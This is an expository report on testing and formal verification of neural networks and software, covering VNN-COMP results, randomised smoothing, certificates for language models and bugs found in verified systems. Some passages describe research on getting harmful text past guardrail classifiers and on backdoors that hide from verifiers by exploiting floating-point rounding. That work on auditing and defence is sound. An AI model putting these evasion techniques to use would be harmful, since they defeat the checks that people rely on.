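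As *DeepSafe* (2017) explains, Reluplex avoids trying every on-off pattern by first solving the linear equations from the weighted sums and dealing with the ReLU units only as needed, which often lets it ignore many of them. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), it could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods.

The usual test consists of ten properties, four checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 problems and refuted it in 47, about a quarter of the total.

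Verifiers can also prove relations between several outputs, which a consistency check can only test on a sample. α,β-CROWN proved the required properties in all 194 problems about networks that help run databases and video streaming. Some of these problems require monotonicity, meaning that a larger input never produces a smaller output. Verifiers refuted the required property in all 50 of a new set of monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu networks.

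### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have held the VNN-COMP competition every year since 2020. The organizers run all the tools on machines of similar cost, with a time limit for each problem, and a wrong answer cancels the points from 15 right ones. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, compared with seven the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN won both years.

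The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties (59%), refuted 1,182 (35%), left 208 undecided (6%) and got one wrong. Nearly a third of the problems came from one set about small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of that set. It left 9% of the other problems undecided.

A tool called SuperSimple shows how much branch and bound adds. It tries a gradient attack, then calculates linear bounds once, without splitting, and it solved 46% of the problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote Vibecheck in two months under the direction of two researchers at Stony Brook University.

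The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the sets.

| Type of network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
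| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Generators of road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGGNet16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every VGGNet16 property it was given and left more than a third of the transformer problems undecided. One reason is that some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so much of the network's calculation comes out nearly the same for every image in the region and few units can switch on or off. In the transformer problems, every pixel can change by one shade.

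Transformers also contain operations that are harder to verify, because their attention layers multiply calculated quantities together and apply exponential functions. Fixing which units are on doesn't make these operations linear, so the bounds stay looser. These transformers were already much simplified, with two or three layers, and labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

The choice of problems also affects the shares. The team that proposed the transformer set removed images that were easy to verify, as well as images for which a gradient attack found an adversarial example, which explains why there are no refutations. The 62% proved therefore doesn't measure how often a proof is possible for ordinary images. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but it gave ten wrong answers on other sets, and false proofs are hard to detect on a set with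 so few known counterexamples.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, describe a trade-off in methods for checking local robustness, which are limited either in the number of neurons they can handle or in the number of inputs that can vary. The result also depends on how far each input can move. One set in the competition concerns networks that recognize objects through an indoor robot's camera, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties. But the camera movements in that set are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a four-thousandth of a degree, and even at that scale six of the properties were false.

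Readers can infer little about what someone has proved from a network's parameter count alone. A claim to have "verified a network with 138 million parameters" could rest on a proof that covers only changes to one pixel of one photograph.

### Randomised smoothing

Bensalem and colleagues think that exact verification is unlikely to scale to modern networks and recommend statistical guarantees instead. For local robustness, the best-known method of this kind is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out in 2019. It works on networks of any size because the tester only has to run the network.

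The tester adds random noise to every pixel of an image, runs the network on the result to get a label, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier gives the most common label. If two images are close together, their noisy versions overlap heavily, so a label that is very common for one can't be rare for the other.

More precisely, suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the label "cat" with probability p, which is more than one half. Then the smoothed classifier also answers "cat" for every image within a distance of

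σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of the bell curve lies to the left. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, the distance is 1.16. In a small colour image with 3,072 values, that is enough to change every value by about 5 shades out of 256, or to change a single value from its minimum to its maximum.

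Nobody knows p exactly, so the tester estimates it. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the label "cat", the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which certifies a distance of 1.23. With 100,000 copies and the same result, the distance grows only to 1.9.

This certificate is stronger than the rule of three in one respect. The step from p to the distance is a mathematical proof, and it covers every image within that distance, including any that a hostile user might choose. Only the estimate of p is statistical, and it needs no assumption about which images users will send, because the tester generates the noise.

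But the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still have adversarial examples near the clean image. The guarantee also requires running the network many times for every image and accepting lower accuracy, because noise strong enough to certify a useful distance also hides detail.

### Certificates for language models

Language models are much harder to verify. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that constraint solvers and bound-based methods still work only on small networks, and that most defences for language models, including the usual safety training, have no provable guarantee. It predicts that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible. So far, researchers have certified narrower claims, using very different definitions of a safe output.

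*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a method based on bounds to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The method certifies that the model's prediction of the next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly, which is not a definition of safety. With changes of up to 0.002, it certified 54% of 50 samples. Some certificates in the experiments were wrong, so the researchers increased a safety factor from 1.5 to 2, which lowered the share to 40%. After that, they found no wrong certificates using sampling and gradient attacks, so the guarantee itself depends on a search that found nothing. The region around each prompt also probably contains no other prompt, since real prompts are made of whole tokens, and the numbers that represent different tokens are usually much further apart.

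Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, studied guardrail classifiers, separate models that flag harmful text. They recorded the numbers that reach a classifier's last layer when it reads each of 10,000 toxic statements, and defined harmful text as the region inside one or more boxes drawn around those numbers. The last layer calculates a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a function that rises with the sum, so the lowest score in a box is at the corner where each number is at whichever end of its range makes the sum smaller.

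They tested classifiers based on three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. In every setting they tried, they found points inside the boxes that the classifier would pass as harmless. However, a corner of a box combines extreme values that may never occur together, and the researchers could not turn any of these points back into a prompt. Even a successful proof would have covered only the last layer, and only text whose numbers fall inside the boxes. For the Llama classifier, a single box missed 77% of the toxic statements kept aside for testing.

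Some certificates bound the elicitation probability of a single prompt, here the chance that it gets a harmful answer. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) count an answer as harmful if an "oracle" labels it so. The oracle can be a list of banned words, another model or a human moderator. If n sampled answers are all harmless, their formula gives an upper bound of about 5.3/n on the probability of a harmful answer, with 99% confidence. The rule of three is a similar bound of about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

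They also calculate a bound with no statistical uncertainty. Their program explores the tree of possible answers, concentrating on branches that look likely to turn harmful, and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones. Once the beginning of an answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, so the program can count the whole branch at once. The total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, so it can prove that a model is at least that likely to answer a prompt harmfully, but it can't prove that the model is safe.

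*BEAVER* (2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's answer obeys a given constraint. The bounds start at 0 and 1. The program adds the probability of each acceptable answer it finds to the lower bound and subtracts the probability of each unacceptable one from the upper bound. The bounds are correct whenever the program stops, but they tighten quickly only if a few answers account for most of the probability. If a model gives each token in a 100-token answer a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about two in ten billion, and the program might have to examine billions of acceptable answers like it.

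*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) covers many prompts at once. A guardrail model checks each answer as the language model writes it, and the system rewrites any passage the guardrail flags. The researchers run this system on a sample of prompts and calculate an upper limit on its risk, which holds with a chosen level of confidence. They define risk as 1 minus the guardrail's score for "safe". The same model therefore filters and grades the answers, so any harmful answer it fails to recognize passes the filter and counts as safe in the calculation. Like the rule of three, the limit doesn't cover hostile users who look for prompts that make the system fail.

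*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies accuracy rather than safety. Its certificates guarantee a model's performance on altered versions of a prompt, allowing for a stated share of failures, such as 10%. Without extra training to make them more stable, the models received such certificates only for some tasks, and to a limited extent.

### Limits in principle

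Some researchers argue that verifying advanced AI is impossible in principle, however fast computers become. Their arguments go back to Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. A general version is Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

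*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) gives a short argument of this kind for the property of always finishing. Suppose a verifier A always returns an answer, and never a false one. Let G be a program that runs A to check whether G always finishes. If A returns yes, G runs forever, and otherwise G stops at once. A can't return yes, because that would make the answer false. So G always finishes, but A can never confirm it.

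A person who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that G finishes. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an artificial general intelligence if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They conclude that no system can be all three, but that systems could still meet looser definitions that are good enough in practice. The person's proof assumes that A never makes a false claim. A second verifier with that assumption built in could also prove that G finishes, although somebody could then write a new program to defeat the second verifier.

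A fixed neural network is hard to verify because of the computation required, not because of undecidability results such as Rice's theorem. A ReLU network has a finite number of on-off patterns, so a verifier with enough time can always decide the kinds of property discussed here. Similarly, a language model with a limit on prompt length accepts a finite number of prompts. Rice's theorem matters more for an AI agent that writes and runs programs with no limit on time or memory, because such an agent could run any program.

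*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) gives a different argument, based on the length of the shortest program that prints a string of data, called the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Hasan considers a record x that contains an AI system's input, its output and a policy. He proves that, for any sound verifier and any large enough n, the verifier can never prove the statement "x complies with the policy, and its complexity is greater than n". If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and then print x. That program would need to contain little more than the number n, which takes only 20 binary digits when n is a million. The program would therefore be shorter than n, so x's complexity could not be greater than n, and the sound verifier would have proved a false statement, which is impossible.

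Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify every compliant record above a certain complexity. This doesn't follow, because it is the claim about complexity that can't be proved. Suppose the record lists a million random readings from the incubator and the heater's power at each, and the policy requires the power to stay between 0 and 100. The record may be extremely complex, but a simple program can check every line and prove that it complies.

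The usual reply to impossibility arguments is that engineers don't need a verifier that works for every system. They only need a proof about the system they intend to use, and they can reject any design for which the verifier returns "unknown". Hasan's own proposal is broadly similar. The system would attach to each output a proof that the output complies with the policy, so the verifier would only have to check the proof.

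Developers of image classifiers already use certified training to make networks easier to verify. It trains a network to have tight bounds as well as to give right answers. Ladner and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Ordinary networks can label more than 95% of these correctly. One network with certified training labelled 84% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove it both correct and robust on 66% when each pixel could change by up to 2 shades. When each pixel could change by up to 8 shades, the network trained for that limit was provably correct and robust on 35%, and it mislabelled 43% of the unaltered photographs.

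## Tests and proofs applied to the same system

A test runs the real system on a few inputs. A proof covers every input in a stated set, but only for a mathematical model of the system, which leaves out most of what happens inside a computer.

The incubator shows how tests and proofs can each miss errors that the other finds. Suppose the programmer stores the sensor reading in a type of variable that can't hold negative numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, 3,000 − 3,001 is −1, and the larger of −1 and 0 is 0, so the heater is off. In a 32-bit variable of this type, the result wraps around to 4,294,967,295, and the program sets the heater to more than 143 million percent power. The two-case proof about the heater is still correct for the formula, but the program no longer calculates that formula. A few tests would reveal the error, because it affects 1,095 of the 4,096 readings. Random tests will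 usually miss the forgotten line for a reading of 3,210, but anyone who tried to prove the program correct would reach that line and find that the proof fails.

Each method can therefore check the other, and researchers have used them this way on both neural networks and conventional software.

### Attacked and certified accuracy

A network's attacked accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which an attack finds no adversarial example. Its certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no adversarial example exists. The share on which the network is actually robust is at least the certified accuracy, because a proof establishes robustness on an image, and at most the attacked accuracy, because a successful attack shows that the network is not robust on that image.

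*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports results from both attacks and proofs for networks that label the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10, when each pixel can change by up to 8 shades. The network with certified training labels 5,369 of the unchanged photographs correctly. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, found adversarial examples for 1,700 of these. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved that another 3,584 have none, which leaves 85 undecided. The share of photographs that the network labels correctly under every allowed change is therefore between 35.84% and 36.69%.

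The proofs also put a lower limit on the attack's detection probability. At most 1,785 of the correctly labelled photographs can have an adversarial example, and the attack found one for 1,700, which is at least 95% of those that have one. When each pixel can change by only 2 shades, the same calculation gives at least 77%. These rates are for flaws the network already had, unlike rates estimated from planted flaws. They may not apply to other kinds of network, because certified training probably makes a network easier to attack as well as to verify.

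The results are very different for networks trained only to resist attacks. The table compares the two kinds of training and includes results from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) for changes of the same size.

| Network | Correct on unaltered photographs | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues, certified training | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
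| Melis and colleagues, attack training | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| De Palma, certified training | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| De Palma, attack training | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0% |

The "about 0%" comes from only ten photographs, none of which α,β-CROWN could prove robust within 1,000 seconds. That alone is weak evidence, since ten failures out of ten would happen about one time in nine even if the verifier could prove a fifth of all photographs robust. But De Palma tried 500 photographs on a similar network, and the verifier proved none of them robust either.

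A certified accuracy of zero means that nobody knows whether an adversarial example exists for about 42% of the photographs, so it doesn't show that a network is fragile. The attack-trained networks do better on ordinary photographs and withstand known attacks more often, so they may well be more robust. Anyone who chooses them for that reason is assuming that the attack missed few adversarial examples.

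A model's measured accuracy under attack can fall when somebody finds a better attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists one defence with 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.4% under a stronger attack, and another whose accuracy dropped from 71.3% to 64.2%. But for most of the leaderboard's 99 entries, the AutoAttack figure is still the lowest known.

The leading network on RobustBench in April 2026 had an attacked accuracy of 73.7%, while the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list is 40.4%. These figures come from different networks, so the 33-point difference does not measure the uncertainty about any one system. The leaderboard lists no certified accuracy for its leader, which is far larger than the seven-layer networks in the table. An older, much weaker entry has both figures, and they are close, at 32.6% attacked and 32.2% certified.

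### False claims for verifiers to judge

Certified accuracy is a true lower limit on robust accuracy only if the verifier is sound. If an attack finds an adversarial example for an image that was certified as robust, the mistake is obvious, but a false proof is much harder to notice when attacks find nothing.

In the 2023 verification competition, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a set of problems about vision transformers, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. Marabou, a competing verifier, reported proofs for all of them. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), these proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou relied on. The competition checks tools mainly by comparing their answers, so it can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

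Zhou and colleagues therefore built a set of problems that included some for which they knew the claimed property was false. They trained 26 small networks that assign lists of 10, 25 or 75 numbers to one of two classes. For each network they generated 20 random inputs and chose a point near each of ten of them to become a counterexample. They planted no counterexample for the other ten, so that developers could not assume every claim was false.

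The training aimed to make the network give the wrong label at each planted point and the right label at every point a gradient attack searched. The wrong label had to win by only a small margin, because a large margin made the planted point easier to find. These goals conflict, and correcting the network at one point often undid the training at another. The researchers therefore trained on the attack's results from the latest 300 rounds together, instead of only the newest ones.

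All 260 planted points became real counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues then searched for counterexamples with AutoAttack and with a gradient attack that used 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps. They kept only the 206 problems in which both attacks failed. Each of these problems had a counterexample in the search region that up to five million steps of gradient search did not find.

The attacks seem to fail because the wrongly labelled areas are tiny. In two networks the researchers examined, a planted point was on average less than 0.001 away from a correctly labelled one, while the attack could change each number by 0.2 or 0.5. The 206 problems show that a network can pass a very thorough search and still break its specification, without the cryptography used in the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. They don't show how often attacks miss ordinary flaws, because the researchers selected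 problems on which the attacks had failed.

Four verifiers then had 100 seconds for each problem. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported 29 of the 206 properties as proved, including 19 of the 20 about vision transformers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly reported up to 10 as proved, depending on the settings. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, but neither could handle the vision transformers.

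α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made their mistakes on the same networks because both calculate bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. Those networks contain a layer that replaces small squares of numbers with their averages. The library assumed that the squares lie side by side, and when they didn't, it calculated wrong bounds without any warning. Comparing the two verifiers would not have exposed the error, since they could agree on the same wrong answer. The library's developers fixed it after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect that its errors came from the connection to Gurobi, a commercial solver, but the exact cause is still unknown.

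### Arithmetic on real machines

Even a verifier with no such bugs can be wrong about the deployed network, because computers round numbers. Many networks calculate in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number. Just above 2^24, or 16,777,216, there is room only for even numbers. Consider the sum

2^24 + 1 − 2^24.

When a computer calculates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in single precision, it rounds 2^24 + 1 back to 2^24 (16,777,216), then subtracts 2^24 and gets 0. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, it gets 1. The order also matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both precisions. A graphics chip that adds many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order from one run to the next.

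Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish a verifier that is sound for the ideal network, with exact arithmetic, from one that is sound for the network as deployed. They proved that several standard ways of calculating bounds are sound for the ideal network but not for the deployed one. If a machine may add numbers in any order, then for some sums the verifier's range leaves out a result the machine can produce. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not solve the problem, because the deployed network would still round.

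To show that the gap matters, the researchers hid backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits. These backdoors responded to the precision or order of the machine's calculations, rather than to something in the input as ordinary backdoors do. Depending on the machine and software, the same network could label 98.11% of the test digits correctly or only 0.11%. The researchers tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on four such backdoors, and every configuration missed at least two.

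Testing would easily catch some of these backdoors. A few dozen ordinary digits are enough to expose a network that gets almost every digit wrong on the machine where it will run. But the tester has to use a set-up in which the backdoor is active. Szász and colleagues tried eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size (the number of images processed at once), and one network was 98.11% accurate in seven of them and 0.11% accurate in the eighth. Six of the ten verifier configurations missed that backdoor, and a tester who used any of the seven would miss it too. Another backdoor, which every verifier missed, never became active in any of the eight combinations, so its danger is still theoretical.

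An attacker chose the weights of these networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found a smaller gap in networks that nobody had tampered with. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove the network robust around it. Then they searched the region the verifier had proved safe for an image that the network would mislabel because of rounding errors. They found such images for several ways of running the same network.

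A developer could require each proof to hold with a small margin. This would probably be enough for an honestly trained network, where rounding errors are tiny, but it would not stop an attacker who designs a network to turn a rounding error into a completely different answer. Jia and Rinard reject such fixes and argue that the verifier must account for rounding in both its own calculations and the network's. They also mention using networks that calculate with whole numbers, which avoids the problem. Szász and colleagues think a practical solution will need strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed order of operations.

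### A verified compiler

Researchers have also tested conventional software that came with proofs. These proofs cover much more of what users care about than proofs of robustness around one photograph do.

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. A mistake in the compiler can make a correct program misbehave, so the compiler is part of the trusted base of most verified software. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. As a kind of consistency check, the researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

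In three years, researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. They found both kinds of error in each of the commercial compilers within a few hours.

One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved large parts of it correct. The proof did not cover CompCert's front end, the part that first processes the program, and Csmith exposed six mistranslations that came from it. In one, a comparison of −1 with a number that could only be 0 or 1 gave the wrong answer. Two more bugs came from CompCert's mathematical model of the PowerPC processor. The model left out the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits, so CompCert could produce instructions that the processor cannot represent. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected them.

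CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations. They had designed Csmith mainly to find errors in the middle part of a compiler, which optimizes the program, and it had found such errors in all the other compilers. Csmith was therefore likely to find errors of that kind in CompCert if there were any, so finding none is strong evidence that the proof had removed them.

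### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for staying consistent when messages arrive late or machines fail. Such protocols are hard to implement correctly because events can happen in so many different orders.

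The researchers define a verified system's trusted base as its specification, its verification tools, and everything it runs on, including libraries, the operating system and the hardware. They read the code and tested it with simulated network and disk failures. They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols, even though they looked specifically for mistakes there. Mature systems without proofs, by contrast, have had many protocol bugs.

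Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Nine of these could make servers crash or hang. Verdi's shim was written as if one read from the network would always return a client's whole request, so it crashed when only part had arrived. It also erased its old backup before safely writing a new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. In Chapar, a duplicated network packet could make a server apply an old update again and overwrite newer data.

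One crash happened inside code that Verdi's developers had verified. A server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind could make another server run out of memory for nested function calls. The crash did not contradict the proof, which did not cover the use of that memory.

Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools accept incorrect programs. The last two were in specifications. IronFleet's servers recognise repeated requests and carry out each one only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the feature part of what they had set out to prove.

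The researchers then wrote tests that skipped the verified code and concentrated on its connections to everything else, which usually amount to a few hundred lines. The tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but the researchers already knew about those bugs when they wrote the tests, so this does not show how many new ones the tests would catch. The study also left out the operating system and the hardware, which may contain more bugs.

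### A compression library and the language it depends on

Lean is a language for writing both programs and proofs that a computer can check. Ten AI agents used it to write lean-zip, a library that compresses files, and to prove it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back exactly the original.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and gave the rest to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105.8 million runs, along with tools that detect memory errors. These are errors in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved, and attackers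 can often exploit them. The agent found none in the verified code.

The theorem about compressing and decompressing probably contributed little to that result. It applies to files that lean-zip itself compressed, while fuzzers mostly supply damaged ones. Claude, which did not know about the proofs, attributed the result largely to Lean's type system, the rules by which Lean rejects many faulty programs before they run. The theorem rules out a different kind of flaw, such as a wrong byte in a decompressed file, which most fuzzers would not detect.

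The agent did find two flaws outside the verified code. One was in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in a 64-bit variable, the sum wraps around to 23, just as the heater's 3,000 − 3,001 wrapped around to a huge number. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into a space of 23 bytes. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file triggered this. The flaw was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time, so it affected other Lean programs too.

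The other flaw was in the lean-zip code that opens ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about this code. It used the size listed in an archive without checking it, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the real file.

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), the security company Trail of Bits reported a problem that affected proofs themselves. It involved a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a text. If a program asked for one byte at an astronomically high position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. Lean lets users settle a step in a proof by running compiled code, so the company could use the definition to prove that the piece was empty and the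 compiled code to prove that it wasn't. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the company could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

The false proof relied on running compiled code, not on an error in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof. A user who settles a step this way must trust the compiler as well as the kernel, and Lean includes this in the list of assumptions it can print for any theorem. A reader who checked the list for the false proof would see the extra assumption, but one who only looked for the mark that means "checked" would not. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the problem in about three hours and the rest within five days.

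### Where the flaws were

| System | Search | Flaws in what was proved | Flaws elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | About six years of processor time | None | 6 in the front end, 2 from the processor model, several crashes |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | More than eight months | None | 11 in the shim layer, 3 in tools, 2 in specifications |
| lean-zip | 105.8 million runs | None | 1 in Lean's runtime, 1 in the archive reader |

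Some of these searches were more likely than others to find a flaw in the proved parts if one existed. The CompCert result is the most convincing, because Csmith had found the same kind of flaw in every other compiler it tested. The lean-zip result is weaker evidence about the proofs, because the fuzzers mostly looked for errors that the proofs did not cover.

The proofs removed flaws that are hard to find by testing. A protocol may fail only when three messages arrive in an unusual order just after a server restarts, and an optimization may go wrong only for a rare combination of instructions. The planted counterexamples in neural networks are also hard to find, because they occupy tiny areas that millions of search steps can miss. A proof covers all these cases, however unlikely they are.

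Most of the remaining flaws arose because the proof relied on false assumptions, for example about how a network delivers data or how large a number a variable can hold. Proving the same theorem again or checking the proof more carefully would not have revealed them. Tests can reveal them because they use the real network, disk and processor. Many were easy to trigger once somebody thought to send half a request or claim an absurd file size.

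Developers who have a proof can therefore test the verified code less and its trusted base more. For a certified image classifier, they would give the verifier some claims known to be false, and run the classifier on ordinary images with exactly the hardware, software and settings it will have in use. They can also shrink the trusted base by proving more, as CompCert's developer did. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three distributed systems, and Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in its shim layer.

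The hardest flaws to find are rare ones in the trusted base, because the proof doesn't cover them and random tests seldom trigger them. One example is the mismatch in Lean's text function, which appeared only at positions far beyond the end of any real text. Trail of Bits found it while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to review code, and recommends more work on independent versions of Lean's kernel, so that a second program can check each proof. A second checker helps most if it shares little code with the first. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT accepted the same false claims because they shared a library.

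## What a proof assumes about the specification and the world

The proofs about CompCert and IronFleet were correct, but both systems failed where the proofs' assumptions did not match the world. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that a proof could not guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. He separated algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which run on physical machines and cause things to happen. People can prove theorems about an algorithm, but whether a machine will behave accordingly is an empirical question, like whether a bridge will hold.

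The incubator illustrates his argument. The two-case proof shows that the program returns 0 for every reading of 3,000 or more, but not that the heater turns off. A worn relay may stick on, or a faulty sensor may report 2,000 when the incubator is already too hot.

### The reply to Fetzer

Ten computer scientists answered in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's target a "straw man" because, they said, nobody in the field had published a claim to guarantee absolutely how a program would run on hardware. Fetzer replied that Dijkstra and another computer scientist, Tony Hoare, had made such claims. He also denied having called verification useless. He argued that a conclusive proof can only be about abstract objects, and that any verification of a physical system is less than conclusive.

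Put that way, the two sides hardly disagreed. The logician Jon Barwise, reviewing the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), treated verification as ordinary applied mathematics. A theorem about a satellite's orbit is strictly about equations, and it applies to the satellite to the extent that the equations describe its motion. Barwise accepted the limits Fetzer identified but didn't share his pessimism. He thought computers were easier to model than most things, because people build them and understand them fairly well.

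Barwise was more worried that a program can carry out an algorithm perfectly when the algorithm is the wrong one for the job. To prove that a whole system does its job, engineers also need a model of its surroundings and its users. He wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling users. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, makes the same distinction. The question for verification is "did I build the system right?", and the question for validation is "did I build the right system?"

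Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that some specifications are true of everything. "The heater is either on or not on" holds for any heater, including a real one made of wire, and the proof takes one step. So, strictly speaking, it is possible to prove something about a physical program. But this proof is worthless, even though it is valid and applies to the real machine, because the specification doesn't rule anything out.

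Paulson (2025) says in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. Paulson asked a colleague what was left to test in seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor) whose developers have verified every function. They still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof doesn't cover, and speed. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended, which no proof could establish.

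### Two proposals to prove AI systems safe

The old dispute matters again because some AI researchers want proofs about what AI systems do to the world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the boldest claims. They want every powerful AI system to carry a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware that will not run anything without one. These systems would mostly be ordinary code, which is easier to verify than neural networks. AI tools would produce the code from algorithms that neural networks had discovered. Physical machines such as drones and DNA synthesisers would also not operate without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI).

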